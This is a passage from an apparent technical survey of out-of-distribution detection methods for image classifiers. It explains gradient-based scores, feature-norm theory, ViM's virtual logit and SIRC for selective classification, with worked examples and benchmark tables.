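For any loss computed from the logits, the L1 norm of the last-layer gradient is the L1 feature norm, U, times a function of the output. When the energy score is positive, U × energy is also such a norm, because it comes from the gradient of half the squared energy score. We therefore learn little about a last-layer score from calling it gradient-based, and the results depend on which output function it uses.

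ExGrad beat GradNorm on average on the small datasets but fell to 69.4% on ImageNet. The opposing directions of its two factors probably contribute to this drop, but they cannot fully explain it. When Igoe and colleagues reversed the output factor so that both factors were higher for ID images, multiplying by the feature norm still lowered the output factor's average AUROC from 79.9% to 74.8%. They do not know why, but suspect that ImageNet's much larger number of classes plays a part.

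Igoe and colleagues also varied the norm, combining twelve ways of measuring the length of h with four output scores. The best of the 48 combinations was energy times a norm of order 0.3, which gives small entries more influence than L1 does. Its average AUROC was 91.7%, compared with 90.1% for MOS, which requires retraining. They note that this comparison isn't fair because they picked the norm using the test data. Their result for U × energy with the L1 norm is more reliable evidence because it didn't come from this search.

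### BatchGrad and the earlier layers

None of this rules out useful gradients in the earlier layers, where the feature-extraction hypothesis places them. Igoe and colleagues argue that GradNorm could not detect missing features anyway. Its gradient describes how to change the weights to make the prediction for one image uniform. The network could make that change without learning anything about what the image contains, because nothing constrains its output on other images.

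They therefore designed BatchGrad, which adds one training image from each class to ExGrad's loss. A change to the weights now has to suit both the new image and the training images, which should require better features. If the hypothesis is right, BatchGrad should do better with gradients from all layers than with those from the last layer alone. Instead, its average AUROC was 78.7% with all layers and 92.5% with the last layer alone.

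That gap comes entirely from one network. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the all-layer version scored 50.5% and 50.2%, which is chance level, while both versions averaged about 93% on the other four pairs. BatchGrad's last-layer results are within about one point of ExGrad's on every pair, so the added training images changed little there, perhaps because the networks already fitted them and their gradients were close to zero. Earlier layers gave no benefit on average, which counts against the hypothesis, but a failure on a single network is weak evidence that their gradients do harm.

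### Why ID images have longer features

Igoe and colleagues show that the feature norm can be useful, but they don't explain why ID images should have longer features. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for networks whose units output zero or a positive number. At any hidden layer, the logits equal a matrix times that layer's features. Replacing every positive entry of the matrix with +1 and every other entry with −1 gives what they call a hidden classifier. Its logit for a class is the sum of the features that count towards the class minus the sum of those that count against it.

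Because the features are never negative, their sum is the feature norm, and no hidden logit can exceed it. A class's hidden logit equals the norm when every active feature counts towards that class. Training pushes the network towards this equality by raising the features that support the correct class and lowering the rest. Under the conditions of the theorem, the feature norm converges to the largest logit of the hidden classifier, so it acts as a confidence score. On this account, GradNorm is the product of two confidence measures.

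Suppose that the first two of four features count towards a class and the other two count against it. An ID image with features (3, 2, 0, 0) has a hidden logit of 5 and a feature norm of 5. An OOD image with features (3, 2, 1, 1) has a lower hidden logit, 3, but a higher norm, 7. Having zeros for the two features that count against the class raises the ID image's logit but not its norm. Park and colleagues correct for this by dividing the norm by the number of active features, which gives 2.5 for the ID image and 1.75 for the OOD image. They call the result the negative-aware norm, or NAN.

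In their experiments, the gap between the norm and the largest hidden logit shrank as a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random labels, its feature norm still separated OOD images from the training images, but not from new CIFAR-10 images. When every training image had the same label, training did not improve the separation. This separation therefore seems to depend on the network learning to tell images apart, whether or not the labels are meaningful.

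The theory assumes that OOD images get lower confidence from the hidden classifier, so it does not guarantee that the feature norm will work for OOD images on which that classifier is overconfident. The plain norm also failed on one of the paper's own networks, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class images together. The norm's average AUROC was 57.99%, compared with 92.32% for NAN.

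NAN also corrects the norm in the opposite direction from the order-0.3 norm that did best for Igoe and colleagues. If two feature vectors have the same sum, the order-0.3 norm is larger for the one that spreads it over more active features, while NAN is larger for the one with fewer. The two teams used different architectures and training methods, so each correction may suit its own network, and using either on another network without testing it is risky.

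### Using more than the length of the gradient

Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients might hold useful information, but argue that existing methods extract nothing from them that the features and outputs do not provide more easily. To answer this objection, a gradient-based method would have to use information missing from the last-layer features and the output, and then outperform comparable detectors that do not use gradients.

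ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues (2023), in *GROOD*, use the direction of a gradient as well as its length. GROOD first averages the training features of each class to get a prototype for that class. It then makes artificial OOD features by mixing training images, at an early layer, with the prototype of their second most likely class. The average of these features is the OOD prototype, o. For a new image, the negative distances from h to all the prototypes serve as logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities, including a probability p_ood for the OOD prototype. GROOD then takes the gradient of the loss for a known class with respect to o:

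g = p_ood · (h − o) / ‖h − o‖

The vector g has length p_ood and points from the OOD prototype to the image's features. The score is the distance from g to the nearest gradient of a training image, so a large distance indicates OOD. The table shows near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, where ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The KNN detector measures the distance to nearby training images using features instead of gradients.

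| Training set | GradNorm | KNN | GROOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.90 / 57.55 | 90.64 / 92.96 | 91.16 / 93.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.13 / 69.14 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 78.90 / 84.44 |
| ImageNet-200 | 72.75 / 84.26 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 83.40 / 92.19 |
| ImageNet-1K | 72.96 / 90.25 | 71.10 / 90.18 | 78.91 / 94.80 |

GROOD beats GradNorm everywhere, but the gradient's direction accounts for little of the gain on CIFAR-10. The L1 norm of g alone gives 89.35% on near-OOD and 92.4% on far-OOD images there. GROOD clearly beats KNN on ImageNet-1K, but the comparison is mixed on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. GROOD also doesn't resolve the objection, because the formula for g contains only features, prototypes and a softmax probability. ElAraby and colleagues derive this formula and note that it makes a backward pass through the network unnecessary.

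A second method looks at how quickly the gradient itself changes. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured curvature with the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives, and summarised it by the trace, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. On ImageNet-1K, the trace over the network's weights was about 1.7 times as large for near-OOD images as for ID images, and 2.3 times as large for far-OOD images. Computing it for every image is expensive, so their detector, FOLD, uses the curvature of the energy score with respect to the features. The trace then simplifies to

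Σₖ pₖ ‖wₖ − w̄‖², where w̄ = Σₖ pₖ wₖ

This measures how widely the weight vectors of the likely classes are spread. It is small for a confident prediction, and also for an uncertain one if the competing classes have similar weights. GradNorm multiplies by the feature length. FOLD instead reduces the influence of that length by dividing h by ‖h‖^α before computing the probabilities.

The table gives AUROC averaged over all OpenOOD test sets for each training set. The GradNorm row averages ElAraby and colleagues' group results, weighted by the number of test sets in each group. AutoFOLD chooses α using only ID images. The last row uses curvature with respect to the logits.

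| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 56.67 | 69.47 | 79.66 | 83.33 |
| FOLD | 92.46 | 81.94 | 88.65 | 85.74 |
| AutoFOLD | 92.46 | 79.76 | 88.37 | 84.38 |
| Logit curvature | 92.52 | 81.27 | 86.35 | 84.10 |

FOLD's lead over GradNorm shrinks from almost 36 points on CIFAR-10 to 2.4 on ImageNet-1K (about one point with AutoFOLD). Most of the CIFAR-10 lead comes from GradNorm's poor result there, since MSP reaches 89.83%. FOLD does not resolve the objection either, because it needs only the features, the probabilities and the last layer's weights. The trace of the logit curvature is Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), which is ExGrad's output factor.

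Park, Jung and colleagues' experiments with α also support Igoe and colleagues' finding that the usefulness of feature length depends on the dataset. Setting α = 1, which removes feature length completely, raised FOLD's AUROC from 89.72% to 92.46% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 87.81% to 62.23% on ImageNet-200.

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering the objection. It builds on the observation that images of the same class have similar gradients in a well-trained network. The method reduces the logits to a single number, such as their average, and takes that number's gradient with respect to the weights of the last hidden layer. It averages these gradients within each class, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions that account for most of the differences between the class averages. For a new image, it subtracts the overall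 average gradient from the image's gradient and computes the share of the remaining length that lies along those directions. This score is the cosine of an angle, so the length of the gradient cancels out.

The gradient of a hidden layer depends on the activations entering that layer, which h and p do not determine, so GradPCA uses information that GradNorm lacks. Seleznova and colleagues compare GradPCA with three other gradient-based detectors but not with GradNorm, so their benchmark does not measure any gain over GradNorm. They also compare it with Kernel PCA, which applies a form of PCA to the network's features, and this is a more direct test of whether gradients are needed.

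On ImageNet, GradPCA had an average AUROC of 90.22% with a BiT network trained only on ImageNet-1K, against 78.65% for Kernel PCA. With a BiT network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, GradPCA's lead shrank to 82.10% against 78.77%, and Kernel PCA had the better FPR95, 56.07% against 66.22%. On CIFAR-100 with a pretrained BiT network, Kernel PCA had the higher AUROC, 95.38% against 94.01%. The two detectors differ in more than their use of gradients, so gradients may not be the cause of even the large lead on the first network.

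## ViM: adding the part of the feature that the logits miss

GradNorm uses the feature vector h only through its length. ViM also uses its direction, to recover information that the last layer discards.

### Directions that leave every logit unchanged

If the number of features N is larger than the number of classes C, h can change in some directions without changing any logit. These directions form the null space of the weight matrix W, which contains every z with Wz = 0. For any such z and any number λ,

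W(h + λz) + b = Wh + b

Suppose a network has three features and two classes, with logits f₁ = h₁ + h₃ and f₂ = h₂ + h₃. The feature vectors (3, 1, 2) and (4, 2, 1) both give logits of 5 and 3, because they differ by (1, 1, −1), which is in the null space of the weight matrix. Any score that uses only the logits or the probabilities is therefore the same for both.

*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) illustrates the effect with an image covered in noise drawn from a network's null space. A person would reject the noisy image at once, but the network's output is the same as for the clean image. This is the reverse of the better-known adversarial example, in which a tiny change to an image greatly changes the output.

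Their score, NuSA (null space analysis), is the share of the feature vector's length that lies outside the null space:

NuSA(x) = √(‖h‖² − ‖h_null‖²) / ‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the Euclidean length of h, and h_null is the part of h in the null space. NuSA is the cosine of the angle between h and the space of directions that affect the logits, so a low value suggests an OOD image. In the example, NuSA is 0.95 for (3, 1, 2) and 0.78 for (4, 2, 1), although their logits are identical.

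Cook and colleagues also added this ratio to the loss when training a small network on CIFAR-10 features. As printed, the extra term favors a low ratio on training images, but the detector flags images with a low ratio as outliers, so the sign of the term may be a misprint. With five known and five unknown classes, NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors but lost to three others, including one based on distances to nearby training points.

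Wang and colleagues instead computed NuSA on an already trained BiT network. It reached an AUROC of 95.50% on Textures, compared with 86.92% for KL Matching, the best score based only on the logits or probabilities. KL Matching computes the KL divergence between an image's softmax output and the average output for each class, and uses the smallest.

NuSA counts every direction that affects the logits, however weakly. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep only the directions with the strongest effect and otherwise compute the same ratio. Like NuSA, their score needs the classifier's weights but no training images.

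### From the null space to the residual

A large null-space component suggests that an image is out-of-distribution only if training images have small ones, and we can't determine that from W alone. The Residual score therefore uses the subspace spanned by the directions that carry most of the training features' energy, and measures how far a new feature vector lies from it.

Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, had already used such a distance, which they call the feature reconstruction error. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 29 directions kept 99.5% of the variance of the 512 features in the outermost layer they examined. They first fitted a probability distribution to each class within the subspace, but saw that an OOD image could still look ordinary there. If its features lie far from the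 subspace but directly above a cluster of training features, projecting them onto the subspace puts them inside the cluster and discards their distance from the subspace, which was the only sign that the image is OOD.

With ordinary PCA, this distance separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 96.7% in the outermost layer, compared with 93.4% for the softmax confidence. In the next layer examined, further from the output, the AUROC fell to 48.5%. A long residual therefore doesn't reliably indicate an OOD image in every layer, and ViM uses only the final features.

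The directions in which training features vary little need not be those that the last layer discards. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) checked this on an ImageNet ResNet-50, using the direction in feature space that raises all logits equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. This direction overlapped most with the directions in which training features vary a lot, especially the one with the highest variance.

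Zöngür and colleagues scored images by how closely their features pointed in the same direction as those of training images, first using only low-variance directions. AUROC on far-OOD images was 71.55%. It rose to 90.62% when they moved the one direction that raises all logits equally into the low-variance group, and it was 92.20% with the null space. Moving along that direction changes the energy score by the amount added to each logit. A detector that uses low-variance directions may therefore need the energy score, which ViM adds as a separate term. However, their score ignores feature length, so it does not directly test Residual. On BiT, Residual did better than NuSA on Textures and iNaturalist.

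### How ViM builds an extra logit

The first step removes the bias from the last layer by moving the origin of feature space to

o = −W⁺b

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. For a network such as BiT, with more features than classes, many choices of origin would cancel the bias, and this formula gives the shortest one. Measured from o, the logits are simply

f = W(h − o)

so each logit is the inner product of the shifted feature vector with the weight vector of a class.

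The second step finds the principal subspace. Wang and colleagues take 200,000 random training images, form a matrix X whose rows are the images' shifted feature vectors, and compute the eigenvectors of XᵀX. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the training features along its eigenvector. The D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace. Ordinary PCA would subtract the average feature vector first, but ViM measures features from o, so a direction can also enter the subspace because the average training feature lies far from o along it.

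The third step puts the remaining N − D eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix R. The residual is the part of the shifted feature vector that lies in these directions, and its length is the Residual score:

r(x) = ‖Rᵀ(h − o)‖

Unlike the energy score, Residual is higher for images that are more likely to be OOD, and so is ViM.

The residual cannot go straight into a softmax with the logits. The softmax exponentiates its inputs, so if residuals were around 0.5 and the largest logits around 12, the residual would have almost no influence. The fourth step therefore rescales it by a constant computed from the sampled training images:

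α = (mean of the largest logit) / (mean residual length)

The product αr is the virtual logit, the logit of an imagined OOD class. On the training images, it is on average as large as the largest real logit. The last step appends it to the C real logits and takes its softmax probability as the score:

ViM(x) = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σⱼ exp(fⱼ))

The sum over the real logits is the exponential of the energy score. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(αr) gives

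ViM(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αr − Energy(x))))

This softmax probability rises whenever αr − Energy(x), the scaled residual minus the energy score, rises. Both therefore rank images in the same order and give the same AUROC and FPR95. The ViM detector in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.vim* skips the softmax and returns the difference directly.

If the network is confident on its training images, a typical one gets a ViM probability of nearly 50%, so the softmax form should not be read as the probability that an image is OOD. This happens because α makes the average virtual logit equal to the average largest logit. The average of αr − Energy over the training sample therefore equals the average of maxᵢ fᵢ − Energy. The latter difference is log MSP, which is close to zero when the network is confident. A threshold chosen on ID data accounts for this by comparing an image's score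 with those of ID images.

### An example with three images

Suppose a network's training images have an average largest logit of 12 and an average residual of 4, so α = 3. The table shows an ordinary ID image and two OOD images, a texture and an animal of an unknown species.

| Image | Residual | Energy | Virtual logit | Virtual logit − energy | ViM probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | 4 | 13 | 12 | −1 | 27% |
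| Texture | 8 | 11 | 24 | 13 | 99.9998% |
| OOD animal | 3 | 10 | 9 | −1 | 27% |

The texture has twice the residual of the ID image, so it is easy to detect. The animal gets the same score as the ID image, so no threshold can separate them.

With a threshold of 12, the energy score alone accepts the ID image and rejects both OOD images, including the animal. ViM gives the animal and the ID image the same score, because the animal's residual is one unit shorter, which lowers its virtual logit by three and exactly cancels the three-point gap in energy. Adding information from the features can therefore make detection worse if an OOD image lies close to the principal subspace.

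### Results on BiT

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on Google's official weights for the 101-layer BiT network, with D = 1,000. For each OOD set, the table shows FPR95 followed by AUROC, both in per cent, and the mean residual length.

| OOD set | Mean residual | MSP | Energy | KL Matching | Mahalanobis | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 64.09 / 87.92 | 74.98 / 84.47 | 33.28 / 92.95 | 64.95 / 85.70 | 80.41 / 76.76 | 55.71 / 89.30 |
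| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 73.72 / 84.16 | 73.42 / 84.77 | 51.51 / 88.96 | 64.32 / 83.10 | 67.85 / 80.58 | 43.96 / 91.54 |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 96.85 / 57.12 | 96.40 / 63.59 | 86.65 / 65.68 | 70.05 / 80.37 | 65.50 / 81.57 | 61.50 / 83.87 |
| Textures | 8.16 | 76.65 / 79.80 | 73.91 / 81.09 | 51.05 / 86.92 | 14.05 / 97.33 | 11.16 / 97.66 | 4.69 / 98.92 |
| Average | | 77.83 / 77.25 | 79.68 / 78.48 | 55.62 / 83.63 | 53.34 / 86.62 | 56.23 / 84.14 | 41.46 / 90.91 |

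ViM has the best average by both measures, and its average AUROC is 4.29 points above that of the runner-up, the Mahalanobis score. It also beats the two scores it combines, Residual and energy, on all four sets. On OpenImage-O, ViM reaches an AUROC of 91.54% while neither of those scores exceeds 85%, so Residual and energy must often fail on different images.

This does not hold on every network. On a ResNet-50d, a modified ResNet-50, the energy score was close to chance on ImageNet-O, with an AUROC of 53.95%. Wang and colleagues found that ViM reached 81.02%, slightly less than Residual alone at 81.15%.

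ViM also did better than GradNorm, which Liu, Lochman and Zach tested with the same BiT weights. ViM's AUROC was about three points higher on iNaturalist and more than 15 points higher on each of the other datasets.

ViM's lead over KL Matching is less even. In AUROC, ViM leads by 18 points on ImageNet-O, 12 on Textures and less than three on OpenImage-O, while KL Matching does better on iNaturalist. However, the selection of ImageNet-O images favours scores that use more than the softmax output, and Textures is easier to do well on than a varied set because it covers a narrow range of images. OpenImage-O has neither problem, so ViM's 7.55-point lower FPR95 there is more convincing than its large AUROC leads on the other two sets.

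ViM is also fast to compute. Once the features of the 17,632 OpenImage-O images were available, Wang and colleagues computed ViM on a CPU in 1.49 seconds, compared with 250 seconds for KL Matching and 2,135 for Mahalanobis. Residual took 1.70 seconds, slightly longer than ViM even though ViM includes it, so differences of a fraction of a second are not meaningful here.

### Why iNaturalist is harder

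On iNaturalist, ViM accepts 55.71% of the OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images (FPR95), while KL Matching accepts 33.28%. ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the energy score, also beats ViM there, with an FPR95 of 48.60% and an AUROC of 91.45%.

Wang and colleagues suggest this is related to the length of the residuals. iNaturalist has the shortest on average, 4.65 compared with 8.16 for Textures. ViM's gain in AUROC over energy roughly follows the same order, with 4.8 points on iNaturalist, 6.8 on OpenImage-O, 17.8 on Textures and 20.3 on ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O is an exception because it has the largest gain but residuals barely longer than OpenImage-O's, probably because energy performs so poorly on it that there is more room to improve. Wang and colleagues list the small gain on OOD sets with short residuals as a limitation of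 ViM.

Their second explanation is that Residual doesn't use information about which class an image resembles, and the plants in iNaturalist differ from known classes only in small details. KL Matching uses class information by comparing an image's output with the typical output for each class. MOS uses even more, dividing the classes into groups and retraining the network so that each group has an "other" class. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MOS had an AUROC of 98.15% on iNaturalist. When they added the same groups to ViM without retraining, its AUROC there rose only from 89.30% to 90.16%. But MOS scored 60.62% on ImageNet-O and 82.35% on Textures, far below ViM.

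The residual can also be short for a reason that has nothing to do with resemblance to the training data. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the residual as a product:

residual = (length of the feature vector) × sin θ

where θ is the angle between the feature vector and the principal subspace. They measure the feature vector from the training average, but the identity holds for any origin, including ViM's. On a ResNet-50, they found that images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures tended to have larger angles than ID images, as one would expect, but also shorter feature vectors. The two effects worked against each other, and the residuals of ID and OOD images often overlapped too much to be of use.

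In the three-image example, suppose the ID image's feature vector has length 20 and the animal's has length 12. The sine of the angle between the vector and the subspace is then 4/20 = 0.20 for the ID image and 3/12 = 0.25 for the animal. The animal's vector makes a larger angle with the subspace, but its residual is shorter (3 versus 4) because the whole vector is shorter.

Short features therefore make OOD images easier to detect with GradNorm, because they lower its score, and harder to detect with Residual, because they shorten the residual. The feature norm's results with BiT's official weights indicate that images from both iNaturalist and Textures tend to have shorter features than ID images. The long residuals of Textures images must then come from much larger angles, while the angles of iNaturalist images compensate less for their short features.

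Guan and colleagues divide the residual by the length of the feature vector and multiply the energy score by one minus that ratio. With feature lengths of 20, 16 and 12 for the ID image, the texture and the animal, the scores are 10.4, 5.5 and 7.5, where higher means ID. Both OOD images now score lower than the ID image. The table compares this product with energy and ViM by AUROC on two ImageNet networks.

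| OOD set | Energy, ResNet-50 | ViM, ResNet-50 | Product, ResNet-50 | Energy, MobileNet | ViM, MobileNet | Product, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95 | 87.13 | 91.09 | 88.91 | 77.47 | 89.62 |
| SUN | 85.89 | 81.67 | 87.55 | 84.50 | 70.24 | 85.80 |
| Places | 82.86 | 77.80 | 84.00 | 81.19 | 68.26 | 81.72 |
| Textures | 85.99 | 96.74 | 92.59 | 85.03 | 92.65 | 91.66 |
| Average | 86.17 | 85.83 | 88.81 | 84.91 | 77.15 | 87.20 |

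As the example of the invented animal suggested it could, ViM improves on energy for Textures but does worse than energy on the other three sets with both networks. On MobileNet, a smaller network with 1,280 features, its average is even below MSP's 79.00%. Wang, Lu and colleagues also found that ViM did worse than energy on iNaturalist with a ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 84.61% against 94.17%.

The product improves on energy for every set, though on Textures it improves less than ViM does. Dividing by the feature length prevents the harm from short OOD features but loses some of ViM's strength on images with very long residuals. The product also requires a positive energy score, because with a negative one a larger residual would make an image look more like ID.

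### Choosing D and α

D is the number of directions in the principal subspace. Wang and colleagues suggest setting D to about the number of classes, following earlier work that represents each class by a single direction. They use 1,000 when the network has more than 1,500 features and 512 otherwise. For networks with fewer features than classes, they recommend setting D to between a third and two thirds of the number of features.

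ViM's results changed little over a wide range of D on both BiT and a vision transformer. Part of the reason may be that α adapts to D. A larger subspace leaves shorter residuals, but α then grows to keep the average virtual logit on the training images the same, so D changes only which images have long residuals relative to the average.

The choice of α matters more, because it sets the weight of the residual relative to the energy score. At α = 0, ViM ranks images by energy alone, and for very large α it ranks them almost entirely by residual. Wang and colleagues chose to give the two equal importance because the OOD inputs are unknown in advance. When they multiplied α by different factors, the original value worked best overall. They also remark that it is easy to tune α for some kinds of OOD images but hard to improve results on all datasets at once.

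The invented images show why. The animal gets a higher ViM score than the ID image only if 3α − 10 is greater than 4α − 13, that is, if α is below 3. The texture in the table scores higher than the ID image at any α, because its residual is longer and its energy is lower. But suppose the network is very confident about another texture, with a residual of 6 and an energy score of 20. It gets a higher ViM score than the ID image only if 6α − 20 is greater than 4α − 13, that is, if α is above 3.5. No value of α satisfies both conditions. At α = 2, ViM catches the animal and misses the confident texture, at α = 4 it does the opposite, and between 3 and 3.5 it catches neither.

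A sample of the expected OOD images would show which of these errors matters more, and Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting D on one if available. But this would tune the detector to those images, and the benefit might not carry over to other kinds of OOD images.

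## SIRC: combining softmax confidence with a feature score

GradNorm and ViM try to separate OOD images from all ID images, including those the network misclassifies. But someone using a classifier also wants to reject its mistakes, and loses nothing if the detector confuses a mistake with an OOD image. Xia and Bouganis therefore study selective classification with OOD data (SCOD), in which the detector should accept correct predictions on ID images and reject both ID mistakes and OOD images.

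They assign a cost to every accepted image. A correct prediction costs nothing, an ID mistake costs β, and an OOD image costs 1 − β, where β is between 0 and 1. The selective risk is the average cost of the accepted images:

risk = (β · accepted mistakes + (1 − β) · accepted OOD images) / all accepted images

If a detector accepts 80 correct predictions, 15 mistakes and 5 OOD images, the risk at β = 0.5 is 10/100, or 0.1. The user can choose β but can't control how many OOD images arrive, and usually doesn't know the number in advance.

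*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) had already studied this task under the name "unknown detection". On its ImageNet benchmark, ODIN and OpenMax, two detectors designed for OOD images, did well at OOD detection but worse than MSP on the combined task.

### How a better OOD detector can be worse at SCOD

Suppose a test set has two correct predictions, one mistake and one OOD image. Score A ranks them from highest to lowest as correct, correct, OOD, mistake. Its AUROC for OOD detection is 67%, because the mistake, which is an ID image, ranks below the OOD image. For SCOD, score A is perfect, since both correct predictions rank above everything else. Score B ranks them as mistake, correct, correct, OOD. Its AUROC for OOD detection is 100%, but no threshold accepts the correct predictions without also accepting the mistake.

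The energy score changes the ranking in a similar way. Xia and Bouganis compared it with MSP on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with iNaturalist as the OOD set. Energy was better at separating OOD images from all ID images. The two scores separated OOD images from correct predictions about equally well, with an AUROC of 94.13% for energy and 94.23% for MSP. But energy was worse at separating mistakes from correct predictions, with an AUROC of 82.05% compared with 90.41% for MSP. Energy was better at OOD detection because it gave mistakes higher scores, closer to those of correct predictions.

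A three-class example shows how this can happen. An image with logits of 12, 12 and 2 has an MSP of 50% and an energy score of 12.7. An image with logits of 10, 2 and 2 has an MSP of 99.9% and an energy score of 10.0. The first image gets the higher energy score, although its top two classes are equally probable. Its high logits may be good evidence that it belongs to a known class, but the prediction has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

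Training fits the softmax probabilities to the labels, so Xia and Bouganis expected scores based on those probabilities to be the best at finding mistakes. The other scores did worse on the same network. The AUROC for detecting mistakes was 80.62% with ViM and 60.17% with GradNorm, while the feature norm (48.06%) and Residual (47.59%) were close to chance.

### The SIRC formula

SIRC, short for softmax information retaining combination, starts from a softmax confidence S₁ and adjusts it with a feature score S₂:

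C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b[S₂ − a]))

S₁ᵐᵃˣ is the highest value that S₁ can take. It is 1 if S₁ is MSP and 0 if S₁ is the negative entropy, Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The negative entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and falls as the prediction spreads over more classes. Both choices of S₂, the feature norm and the negative residual, are meant to be lower for OOD images.

The first factor, S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁, measures how far the softmax is from full confidence. The second factor multiplies this doubt by a number greater than one, which grows as S₂ falls. Xia and Bouganis set the two constants from the mean and standard deviation of S₂ on ID data:

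a = mean − 3 · standard deviation, b = 1 / standard deviation

With these settings, the multiplier is 1.05 when S₂ is at its ID mean, 2 at three standard deviations below the mean, and 21 at six. It therefore changes little unless S₂ is unusually low.

Suppose S₁ is MSP, and S₂ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 on ID images. Then a = 7 and b = 1.

| Image | S₁ | S₂ | Multiplier | SIRC score |
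|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ID image | 0.95 | 10 | 1.05 | −0.052 |
| OOD image with the same confidence | 0.95 | 6 | 3.72 | −0.186 |
| OOD image with extreme confidence | 0.999 | 4 | 21.1 | −0.021 |

MSP does not separate the first two images, while SIRC gives the OOD image a clearly lower score. The third image has the most unusual features of the three, but it outranks the ordinary ID image because its doubt is only 0.001, which stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by 21. It would rank below the ordinary image only if S₂ fell to about 3, seven standard deviations below the mean. At a confidence of exactly 1, the score is zero, the highest possible, whatever the value of S₂, so SIRC cannot detect an extremely confident error.

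### Comparing SIRC with a sum and a product

ViM adds its two parts, and GradNorm multiplies its two factors. Xia and Bouganis compared these ways of combining scores with SIRC by applying all three to the same S₁ and S₂. For a given threshold, each rule determines the lowest S₁ at which the detector accepts an image with a particular S₂. As S₂ varies, this minimum traces a straight line for the sum and a hyperbola for the product. For SIRC, with a threshold t below zero, it traces an S-shaped curve:

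S₁ = S₁ᵐᵃˣ + t / (1 + exp(−b[S₂ − a]))

For the same example, the table shows the lowest MSP that each rule accepts, with thresholds chosen so that an image with an average S₂ needs an MSP of 0.905. The sum is S₁ + 0.02 · S₂. The product in the last column uses S₂ + 90 instead of S₂.

| S₂ | SIRC | Sum | Product | Product after adding 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.901 | 0.865 | 0.754 | 0.887 |
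| 10 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 8 | 0.927 | 0.945 | Rejects all | 0.923 |
| 6 | 0.973 | 0.985 | Rejects all | 0.943 |
| 4 | 0.995 | Rejects all | Rejects all | 0.963 |

Most ID images in this example have an S₂ between 8 and 12. If S₂ is unrelated to whether a prediction is correct, differences within this range should not affect the decision. Across the range, the minimum MSP needed for acceptance changes by less than 0.03 for SIRC and by 0.08 for the sum. The product goes from accepting an MSP of 0.754 to rejecting everything. A smaller weight on S₂ would make the sum less sensitive to this variation, but also less sensitive to the low values that indicate OOD images.

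Adding 90 to every S₂ value doesn't change the information in S₂. SIRC's ranking stays the same because a also increases by 90, but the product can rank inputs differently. The feature norm's influence on GradNorm therefore depends on how much the norm varies relative to its mean, which differs between networks.

SIRC assumes that S₂ is lower for OOD images and that it does not separate mistakes from correct predictions. A user can check the second assumption on labelled ID data. It holds well on ResNet-50, where both feature scores are near chance on mistakes, but not on DenseNet-121, where the feature norm has an AUROC of 36.87%, so mistakes tend to have larger feature norms than correct predictions. Still, combining the norm with MSP on DenseNet-121 lowered the AUROC for mistakes only from 90.31% to 90.22%.

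### Results on ImageNet-200

The main test used ImageNet-200, the 200-class subset from the unknown-detection benchmark. Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks, which misclassified 19.01% of ID test images on average. Among the OOD datasets, Near-ImageNet-200 contains ImageNet classes similar to the 200 but not among them, and Caltech-45 contains 45 classes from another collection of everyday objects. Colonoscopy consists of video frames, Colorectal of microscope images of cancer tissue, and Noise of random pixels. The longer journal version, *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (Xia and Bouganis, 2024), added SpaceNet, which contains satellite images of Rio de Janeiro.

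The table compares each group of images with correct ID predictions. It gives AUROC followed by FPR95, which here is the share of the group accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions. SIRC uses entropy and the residual.

| Images to reject | MSP | Entropy | Energy | Residual | GradNorm | ViM | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID mistakes | 90.41 / 52.13 | 90.07 / 54.05 | 82.05 / 69.79 | 47.59 / 96.45 | 60.17 / 87.88 | 80.62 / 78.13 | 90.13 / 54.01 |
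| Near-ImageNet-200 | 85.59 / 59.74 | 85.91 / 58.47 | 81.96 / 68.70 | 44.30 / 96.79 | 62.90 / 86.89 | 78.90 / 80.30 | 85.85 / 58.93 |
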